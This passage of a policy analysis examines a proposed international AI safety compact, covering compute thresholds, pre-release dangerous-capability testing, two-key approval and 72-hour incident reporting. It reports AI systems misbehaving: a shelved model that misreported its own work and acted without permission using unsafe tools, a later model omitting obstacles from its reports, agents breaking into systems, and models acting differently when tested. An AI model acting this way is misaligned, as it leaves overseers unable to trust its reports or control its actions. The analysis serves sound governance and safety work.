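The paper gives several examples of events that could have this effect. AI failures might spread through financial markets and freeze them, or an autonomous weapon might provoke a deadly response. A model's failure might also reveal what Chatham House calls "a clear gap between assumed and actual human control".

The Hugging Face attack, which became public in July, somewhat resembled the last example. Two months later the United States and China agreed on their incident channel, and Congress now has stronger bills before it than it had in June. Both may have other causes, including Mythos and the talks under way since May. None of the eight governments has responded with a new binding law that is in force, and the United States still rejects international rules.

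Events in 2026 therefore support part of the Chatham House argument. Warnings led rivals to start talks, which suggests that governments do not need a catastrophe to do so. However, their agreements so far require very little of them, and the paper's prediction is about more demanding commitments. If the prediction is right, the group has a serious problem, because it wants rules before the first catastrophe.

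### How far convergence has gone

The evidence supports the group's claim insofar as governments share worries, most clearly about cyberattacks and terrorists' use of AI. They agree less about loss of control. The Brookings experts could not agree on whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously without evidence of human-level AI, and Trump calls the technology "almost completely good". The American–Chinese talks have hardly covered manipulation.

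The claim that governments are converging also holds for legal texts if it is limited to the EU, South Korea, China and some American states. India, Brazil, South Africa and the UAE have not yet put into force a law aimed at frontier models, though India has guidelines. Including all eight makes the trend look global when only a few have such laws.

Governments have not yet converged on binding duties. The EU and California impose them, but the US federal government relies on voluntary commitments, and China's binding rules focus mainly on other harms. This is the most important gap for a compact, because the United States and China would have to turn their voluntary or general measures into specific obligations.

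None of the eight governments has announced that it will accept another's safety tests of a frontier model. The incident channel may be an early sign of whether the United States and China could come to accept each other's tests. To use it, each will have to decide which events are serious enough to report and believe what the other reports.

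## Computing power as the test of which models are covered

Before governments can accept each other's safety tests, they have to agree which models need testing. The Strategic Foresight Group proposes deciding this mainly by how much computation is used to train a model. The Forbes article that GCSP reprinted describes a reference band of at least roughly 10^26 to 10^27 training FLOPs, paired with demonstrated abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Governments would review the band as algorithms improve. In the launch remarks quoted by the ICT4Peace Foundation, Waslekar mentioned the computation but not the abilities.

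The top of the band is ten times the bottom, so a developer whose model took 3 × 10^26 FLOPs could not tell whether the rules applied. Negotiators would have to pick one number, with no agreed figure to start from. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only four include a threshold for banning training runs, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOPs.

### Estimating the size of a training run

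A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. This gives a rule of thumb:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these "active" parameters count. For a model with 1 trillion active parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens, the result is

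6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 FLOPs.

Suppose the developer has 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its top speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Together they perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second and finish in 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, the chips would cost more than $900 million.

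A run of 10^27 FLOPs in the same time would take 300,000 such chips. This is consistent with the estimate of a researcher in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, who puts the minimum at 200,000 and thinks the true number is probably higher. The same article cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that this run used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs, about a fifth as many as the example above.

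The formula covers pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The formula leaves out the computation used for this second stage.

### What the existing thresholds trigger

| Instrument | Computation | Other conditions | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 | None for the basic duties; annual revenue above $500 million for the rest | Basic: transparency and incident reports, whistleblower protections. Larger companies: a published safety framework and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
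| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | A safety framework and incident reports |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | None, but the European Commission can also designate models below the line for their abilities or impact | Model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| South Korea's decree | About 10^26 | Advanced abilities and effects on society | Risk assessment and reduction, with results sent to the science ministry |
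| China's TC260 framework | Near 10^26 | Part of a system of risk tiers | Recommended safeguards only |

The Californian definitions come from the California Department of Technology, which quotes the statute, and the duties come from National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A large developer that breaks the rules risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, about a thousandth of the cost of the chips in the example. The duties are also light. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill set no standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

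*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives New York's threshold as 10^26 too. Illinois has since passed a law of the same general type, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The figures for South Korea and China are from the Forbes article, which calls them reference points.

The article describes "a rough consensus" forming around computation. The governments in the table broadly agree on using this measure, and the American states and South Korea also agree on the number. But the EU's threshold is a tenth of theirs. No instrument in the table uses 10^27, so the upper part of the group's range is higher than any threshold these governments have adopted.

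### How many models each line would catch

Companies rarely publish their training computation, so the public counts are incomplete and some are old.

| Threshold | Models documented in public | Projection or later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 33 by mid-2025, and 22 more that might qualify | Tens more expected during 2026 |
| 10^26 | Two by mid-2025 (Grok-3 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4), then Grok 4 | About 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 |
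| 10^27 | None | The largest known run, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10^26 |

The first column of counts comes from Epoch AI's list of large models and, for Grok 4, from Epoch AI's summary of its findings. The expectation for 10^25 is from Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the count for 10^26 by extending past trends in spending and chip performance. It also projected more than 200 models above that line by 2030. It included only notable, publicly known models and counted a model and its retrained versions as one.

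On 4 December Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a reason to doubt that projection. He said that most of the Claude models the company released this year took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, and some took far less. These include models that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, adds that McCandlish thinks outsiders have generally overestimated how much computation Claude needs. Other companies may have more models above 10^26 FLOPs, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it cannot see their figures.

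A compact with a threshold of 10^27 might therefore cover a handful of models or none. At 10^26, it would miss most of this year's models from one leading developer. At 10^25, it would cover dozens, including many that are several years old and no longer considered frontier models.

### The case for counting computation

The legal site Lawfare explains that SB 53 uses computation because of "scaling laws". Researchers have found that models tend to become more capable as developers use more computation to train them. No other measure linked to ability is available so early. A company has to decide how many chips to use and for how long before training starts, so it can usually tell in advance whether the rules will apply.

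Tests of a model's abilities come later than measurements of computing power and find only what the testers think to look for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives these limits as a main argument for using computing power, which it regards as an indirect but objective proxy for risk. A model above the threshold would get attention even if nobody had yet imagined how it might fail.

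A high threshold should spare small developers and leave regulators with few models to examine. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supported 10^26, arguing that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That premise no longer holds if Epoch AI's projection of 30 models is even roughly right, although 30 would still be a manageable number for a regulator.

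Outsiders can find a large data centre but cannot see what its chips are doing, so the claim that large runs are hard to hide is only half true. A run at the threshold also now takes up only a small part of the largest sites' capacity. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the biggest data centre of December 2025 could do more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOPs would take about a week. Lee expects a Microsoft site to manage more than 225 GPT-4-size runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time for a 10^26 run to about 15 hours.

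Regulators therefore depend on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the jurisdictions it examined has an independent technical way to check the reported figures or whether a company has disclosed all its runs. Outside estimates are too rough to settle a close case. When a company publishes no details, Epoch AI often works backwards from the model's test scores, and these estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that it put at 10^26 could easily have used half or twice that much computation. The method is also circular if the estimate is then used to predict the model's ability.

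### What the count misses

If training keeps getting more efficient at the rate assumed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOPs of training today will take fewer than even the EU's threshold in a little over two years.

Rising spending, by contrast, increases the computation used to train frontier language models, which has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A fixed threshold therefore catches more and more ordinary models while dangerous abilities become possible below it. Raising the threshold would fix the first problem and worsen the second, which helps explain why people who agree that the thresholds are out of date want to move them in opposite directions. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pressed for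 a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Anthropic has recommended since June that American rules for large developers start at 10^25.

**Computation after pretraining.** Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on 4 December that show how much reinforcement learning can add. Kaplan was answering a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to limit AI development by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the numbers, with abilities scored on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests:

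| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o. A limit based on pretraining computation would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the stronger o3. Existing laws are less open to this objection than they seem, because SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU counts cumulative computation too. The flaw would be serious in a compact that counted only pretraining.

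**Computation when answering.** A model can also do better if it uses more computation on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that none imposes duties based on this computation. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a model with frontier abilities without crossing a training threshold. Three involve adapting, reusing or enlarging existing models. The fourth is to use more computation when answering, which needs no extra training.

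Adding this computation to the total would not work well. Answering takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. The trillion-parameter model in the example would use only 2 × 10^19 FLOPs to write 10 million tokens on one hard problem, which is a five-millionth of the threshold and too little to matter. Over 50 trillion tokens for all its customers, it would reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, but that figure mainly measures how popular the model is.

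**Training on another model's outputs.** In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOPs, less than a fiftieth of the threshold in California's SB 53, yet the model may pick up much of what the large one can do in some fields. SB 53 counts changes that a developer makes to a preceding model but does not clearly cover imitation of another developer's model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

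**Specialised models.** Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs and found no public ones. Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the formula gives about 2 × 10^24 FLOPs. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, addressed this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The compact's "two-key" system for dangerous scientific models could serve the same purpose, but only if its members use a test other than the 10^26 threshold to select those models.

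### A threshold as a screening test

Defenders of thresholds reply that officials would use the number only to decide whom to examine. A developer whose model is harmless can show this in the examination. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concedes that most risks vary continuously while any threshold draws a sharp line, and it treats the choice of threshold as a compromise between what matters and what officials can measure.

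The reply works for harmless models above the line but not for dangerous models below it, which nobody examines. Doctors face the same problem with screening tests, and they usually set the tests to flag too many people, since a follow-up can clear the healthy ones. By that reasoning, 10^25 is a better threshold than 10^27. But the reasoning depends on an easy follow-up, and the compact's would be more burdensome than California's because it involves testing before release as well as a published report.

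On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, argued that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, about a hundredth of the computation associated with leading models, would burden small firms with costs and favour rich ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). The objection is much weaker if the lower threshold applies only to large developers, which is how McCandlish described Anthropic's proposal. McCandlish also accepted that the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

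California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on a computation threshold of 10^26. That may be right, but another possible reason is the law's definition of an incident, which covers a loss of control only when someone dies or is injured. Lowering the computation threshold would not change that definition.

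### Adding a test of ability

The effect of combining a computing threshold with an ability test depends on whether a model must meet both conditions or just one. The Forbes article's wording suggests both, as in South Korea. The ability test could then only remove models from the list, so an efficient model below 10^26 would not be covered, however dangerous it was. The EU's law is closer to requiring just one, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. This could cover efficient, distilled and specialised models, but only if somebody has already found out what they can do. That requires tests, and a decision about who must run them on models that meet no threshold.

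The group's phrase about abilities beyond the previous state of the art could also exclude dangerous models. Suppose one company releases the first model that can plan a serious cyberattack on its own, and a second company matches it six months later with an open-weight model. On a literal reading, the compact would not cover the second model because it is not ahead of the state of the art, even though it could do more harm. A fixed level of ability would avoid this if it described what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, without comparing it to other models.

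Developers cannot run ability tests before the model exists, so these tests also lack the main advantage of counting computation, which is early warning. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update SB 53's definitions. It must take account of international standards and favour definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. These last two aims conflict, because developers can estimate computation before training but outsiders struggle to verify it, while the reverse is true of most ability tests. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) counts the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

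Laws could instead select companies by revenue or spending. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a training cost of $100 million, and SB 53 uses revenue for its stricter duties. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #179 Part 2* that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, applied its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. Such tests are easy to audit and can cover a company's efficient models along with its large ones. A revenue test would miss a new company that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell, and a state laboratory might not publish accounts. AI spending is a better measure than revenue for an international agreement, though governments would still need access to developers' accounts.

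Kaplan would combine several kinds of evidence, including scores on general ability tests, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. ICT4Peace (2026), in a paper from the month of the launch, also recommends a threshold based on both computation and capability. It follows the example of the banking rules that came after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system. Those rules are a useful precedent because regulators score banks on factors besides size, such as their links to other banks and how hard they would be to replace. Regulators also update the list of about 30 banks every year.

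Someone has to update the threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that any threshold in law must be able to change, and uses pretraining computation as its example of a measure that went wrong. The European Commission can revise the EU's number quickly, without a new law, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although the figure dates from 2023 and experts and member governments had asked for a change. A compact whose members all had to approve each revision would probably be slower. Its members could let a standing technical committee set the number, but the committee would then decide which companies' models the rules cover, and the United States has said it does not want any international body to have that power.

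## Safety testing before release, and who may approve it

A model that falls under the compact has to be tested to find out what it can do. The Forbes article that GCSP reprinted calls testing before release the strongest point of agreement among governments. That agreement is mostly about timing. Governments differ on who should run the tests, and few let anyone but the developer stop a release.

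### How a dangerous-capability test works

Testers want to know whether a model could help somebody do serious harm, or do it unaided. They usually work through five steps:

1. **Task:** they give the model a job that resembles the real danger but harms nobody.
2. **Comparison:** they find out how well people do without the model, or how well earlier models did.
3. **Threshold:** they decide which result would be worrying, ideally before they see any.
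4. **Safeguard check:** they switch the safeguards off to see the model's full ability, then on to see whether a determined user can get round them.
5. **Decision:** the developer releases the model, fixes it and tests again, limits it to approved customers, or holds it back.

The details depend on the danger. Typical designs look like this:

| | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
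| Task | Break into a simulated company network | Plan or correct laboratory work on harmless stand-ins | Copy itself on a closed network, or do AI research alone |
| Comparison | Professional hackers, earlier models | Novices with the internet but without the model | Engineers with the same tools and time |
| Possible threshold | Beats well-defended systems without human help | Novices do much better with the model | Does work that would take a skilled researcher weeks |
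| Safeguard check | Does it refuse to attack? | Do it and its filters block disguised requests? | Do monitors notice, and can operators stop it? |
| Possible decision | Give the strongest functions only to vetted defenders | Repair the filters and repeat the test | Keep it off the internet until the controls work |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, went through tests of all three kinds. Britain's AI Security Institute ran a cyber test on a simulated network that took it five months to build. The institute had not expected any model released in 2026 to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every attempt it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. OpenAI supplied versions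 without the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks.

The model had to obtain the encrypted form of an administrator's password. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that the network was simpler than a real company's and had no security staff watching for intruders. The test therefore could not show whether the model would have gone unnoticed. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought the network was probably better defended than many real ones.

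SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, tested the model's biological abilities. It received several versions, including one with no biological safeguards and one without the outer filters that block dangerous exchanges. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the filters rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all such requests. The versions with full safeguards had always refused them, so the flaw was in a backup layer, but an outside tester found it early enough for OpenAI to fix it before the launch.

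OpenAI assessed autonomy partly by asking how much the model could contribute to AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that this was its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The model also met the "High" threshold for biological and chemical abilities and the "Critical" one for cybersecurity. OpenAI responded to these results by adding precautions, and it released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. If the compact's accord bans a model for what it is capable of, the same results could lead to a ban.

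The choice of baseline can also change the outcome. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 compared a model's help with biology to that of the tools available in 2021. If testers compared new models with today's open-weight models instead, each one might seem to add little, even if the total increase in help since 2021 was large. The compact's protocol would have to specify a baseline, or two countries could test the same model properly and reach opposite conclusions.

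Experiments with novices need many participants as well. Suppose 5 of 50 people complete a laboratory task without a model, and 10 of another 50 complete it with one. The success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 3 to 17 points, which would be good evidence that the model helps but would not show precisely how much.

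### What a clean result proves

Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one, or that its safeguards never fail. Suppose a safeguard fails with probability *p* each time somebody tries to get past it. The chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^1000, and this is still about 5% when *p* is 0.3%:

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

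After 1,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. If people use the model 10 million times in similar ways, it could still fail up to about 30,000 times. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

Even that calculation holds only if the trials resemble real use. Attackers search for a request that works, then reuse and share it, so a low average failure rate offers little protection against them. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

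GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on the British network, which is much more informative than 12 failures would have been. If its true success rate there were 78%, it would have had only a 5% chance of succeeding every time, so its true rate is very probably higher. Twelve failures would still have been consistent with a success rate of up to 22%. An attacker with a 22% chance per attempt has about a 92% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts, which would cost less than $1,700 at $168 each.

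Governments that agreed on a fixed set of tests would also soon need new ones, because even good tests become less useful as models improve. Once a model breaks into a test network every time, that network can no longer show whether the next model is better at breaking in, though it can still show which is faster or cheaper. The institute thinks the models can probably do more than its results show.

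### Who tests, and with what power

| System | Who tests | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Government, if the developer agrees | None |
| Agreements with the US Commerce Department | A centre in the department, by agreement | None |
| EU AI Act | Developer; the European Commission can also test | No permission needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
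| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, with developers' cooperation | None |
| China's 2023 measures | Companies and regulators, for some public services | Can delay a launch, mainly over content |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory–Concordia framework | Developer | Developer's own decision |
| G42 framework | Developer | Developer's own decision |

President Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is narrower than the Forbes article suggests. Its model assessments cover only cyber abilities. After a classified assessment, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. The voluntary access period of up to 30 days comes before a developer shares a model with other "trusted partners", who may receive it before the public does.

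An earlier draft of the executive order had allowed 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, called the change a minor win for the technology industry. It also mentioned continuing fear that the voluntary system would become mandatory, although the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Outsiders can hardly judge how the order has worked. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework, but it would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It also kept the testing metrics secret (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI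 models remains hidden*). Without it, outsiders cannot check which results would worry the government, let alone whether a test has changed a release.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has been more open. In May it announced agreements to test unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none, and that experts from across government can take part. But an analyst told Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, that the center had fewer staff and less computing power than the companies. It also had no permanent legal standing, so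 a later administration could close it more easily than an agency created by Congress.

In September the government turned to company audits. Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord under which each company would monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or which standards they apply. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards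 by 31 January. It is therefore too early to judge the audits.

The EU has more power. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, including by attacking their safeguards, and to reduce the risks they find. Developers do not need permission to release a model, but if the Commission later finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict the model or take it off the market.

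China comes closest to government approval before release. Its 2023 measures provide for security assessments, but these mostly concern content. The Shanghai AI Laboratory–Concordia framework calls for testing models for abilities that pose extreme risks. G42's framework adds scrutiny as a model's abilities cross set thresholds. But the Shanghai laboratory and G42 both build models, so each would be applying its own rules to its own models.

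The British institute has probably published the most striking test result of the year, but it depends on developers for access to their models. The public learned of the result about two weeks after OpenAI released the model.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two ways, in a *Wall Street Journal* interview reprinted by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

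These were alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend. Their results are harder to judge than those of a break-in test, and a different company might have accepted them. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and making it persistent enough to get past obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to what the company calls "laziness".

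OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at a bad time for its business, a day before its annual developer conference and on the same day Anthropic launched a new model, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a product without an order from a regulator.

But OpenAI set the standard, judged the results and made the decision. If it had chosen to release the model, no federal agency could have refused permission. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, that model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which sounds somewhat like the dishonesty that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. There may be a good reason why one model passed and the other did not, but an outside body with a veto could have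 required OpenAI to explain it.

### Who would hold the second key?

The compact's two-key system would add such a body. The system resembles the controls on American-made Thor nuclear missiles in Britain around 1960, which needed one key from a British officer and another from an American.

A second review helps most if it is separate from the first. Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly approves one dangerous model in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only one in a hundred. But if the second reviewer relies on the developer's tests, the two will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could stay close to one in ten. Requiring both approvals also blocks more harmless models. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of them, together they will block almost 10%.

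Founding Fuel describes the system as applying to "the most dangerous scientific models". Read narrowly, this might mean only specialised models for biology or chemistry. But GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model, met OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical abilities. It would make more sense to require the second approval for any model that crosses such a threshold, whatever its developer built it for. Somebody would then have to test every frontier model to find out which ones need it.

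The independent body could be a private auditor, a national agency or an international panel. Auditors can build expertise across many companies. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarises a summit session in which a speaker hoped for a wide range of outside evaluators, similar to accounting auditors. Accounting also shows the danger of letting a company choose and pay its own examiner. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, while earning about $52 million a year from it in audit and consulting fees.

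A national agency can have legal powers and access to secrets, but politicians may interfere with it. CAISI's previous director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials had worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Other countries might also suspect an agency of being too lenient with domestic companies. They would probably trust an international panel more, but the United States rejects that kind of authority and the Strategic Foresight Group does not want a central regulator.

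The compact's design suggests that national agencies would approve releases, since they would apply its standards. To be credible, an agency would need its own testers, a protected budget and a duty to publish the reasons for its decisions, with secret details removed. A US agency would also need a new law, such as the MONITOR Act, to let it refuse a release. Florida's attorney general has instead asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety verification.

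A developer whose model the agency rejected should be able to submit new tests and appeal to experts who took no part in the first decision. The agency would need a deadline, or it could block a model by doing nothing. If it missed the deadline, it could allow a limited release of a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer could still withdraw it. Open weights should not be released without the agency's explicit approval. Developers' appeals would correct only wrongful refusals, so other members of the compact might also need a right to request a review of an approval.

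### Models that a release test reaches too late

According to Mint's reprint, many of this year's publicly known break-ins by OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never meant to release. Neither key would have applied to those models. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. That bar protects customers, but not the outsiders whom an internal agent might harm.

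The White House accord asks companies to monitor models during training as well as after release, so it applies earlier than the compact does, at least as written. A two-key rule could also apply before release if developers needed the second approval to give a powerful model wide access to their own systems. Developers would object to the delay, since they use these models in their daily work.

Models with open weights need a different test. When a model stays on the developer's computers, testers can count its filters and account checks as protections. Users who download a model can remove them, so SecureBio's results for the version without safeguards would matter far more than the public version's refusals. Testers should also retrain the model for dangerous tasks, as a capable attacker would, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

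### Making one country's results useful in another

SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, gave preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, less than three weeks after receiving the model. If eight countries each required a similar test, one after another, a developer could wait almost five months. Common standards would avoid most of that delay and help governments that cannot afford their own testing institute.

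Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted one another's safety data on chemicals if the laboratories followed agreed methods. India, Brazil and South Africa have also joined the system. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow a chemical. The compact could work the same way, so that Brazil could accept a British finding about an AI model and still refuse to let people use the model.

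For this to work, testers would have to report which version they tested, which safeguards were on, which tools and how much computing power the model had, and how many attempts it made. They would also need to use the same comparison group. The British institute's open-source Inspect software already makes tests easier to repeat. Companies have a reason to cooperate. OpenAI (2026) has written one framework to explain how its practices match both California's law and the EU's code of practice, and it supports compatible international ways of measuring capabilities.

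Secrecy is the main obstacle. If governments published a detailed test for biological weapons, they might teach people how to make them, and developers could train a model to pass any test they had seen. The American agreements therefore allow testing in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. But China would have little reason to accept a passing result from the NSA if it could not see the test, and the United States would be just as suspicious of a secret Chinese test.

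The Forbes article suggests keeping some tests classified and standardising others for open use. Governments could check whether their secret tests are comparable by running them on the same open-weight model and exchanging only the scores. If two countries ranked several open-weight models in the same order, each would have some reason to trust the other's results. Matching rankings would not prove that either country was reporting honestly about a model that only it could examine.

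### What governments could agree on now

Shared tests could already show that a model can break into a particular kind of network, that it follows instructions less well than the previous version, or that its filters fail against a known trick. Governments could agree that any of these findings should delay a release until the developer has dealt with it. The developer could do this by repairing the safeguards or restricting access, even if the model kept the underlying ability.

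There is not yet an agreed test that certifies a model as safe. An approval would have to list the dangers testers looked for and the model versions they examined. It would lapse whenever the developer changed the model or its safeguards in a way that could affect the results.

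## Reporting serious incidents within 72 hours

Testers will miss some dangers, so governments also need to hear about failures that happen during or after the tests. The Forbes article that GCSP reprinted proposes a standard definition of a critical safety incident and a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting one. The definition could include:

- theft of model weights
- autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm
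- failure of biological safeguards
- deception that gets round safety measures
- behaviour outside intended limits
- a significant loss of control

Only the cyberattacks would have to cause harm before they counted.

### A duty, a register and an exchange

Accounts of the proposal differ on whether companies would have to report anything. The Free Press Journal, a Mumbai newspaper, describes "mandatory reporting" within about 72 hours. At the launch, according to ICT4Peace, Waslekar said only that countries could agree on "maintaining a register of dangerous incidents". A government could compile such a register from news reports and other sources without requiring companies to report incidents.

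The compact's third pillar, the International AI Incident Reporting Exchange, would collect much more, including many problems that had harmed nobody. According to the passage Founding Fuel quotes, it would cover near misses, red-team findings (what testers learn by attacking a model), safety failures, incidents in high-risk systems and newly discovered vulnerabilities.

The three ideas are easier to reconcile if reporting and sharing are treated as separate tasks. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the American standards agency, makes this distinction. Developers, researchers and governments share information with one another continuously, whereas an incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority. A 72-hour deadline suits formal notices but is a poor fit for most red-team findings,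 because testers produce them all the time and few are urgent.

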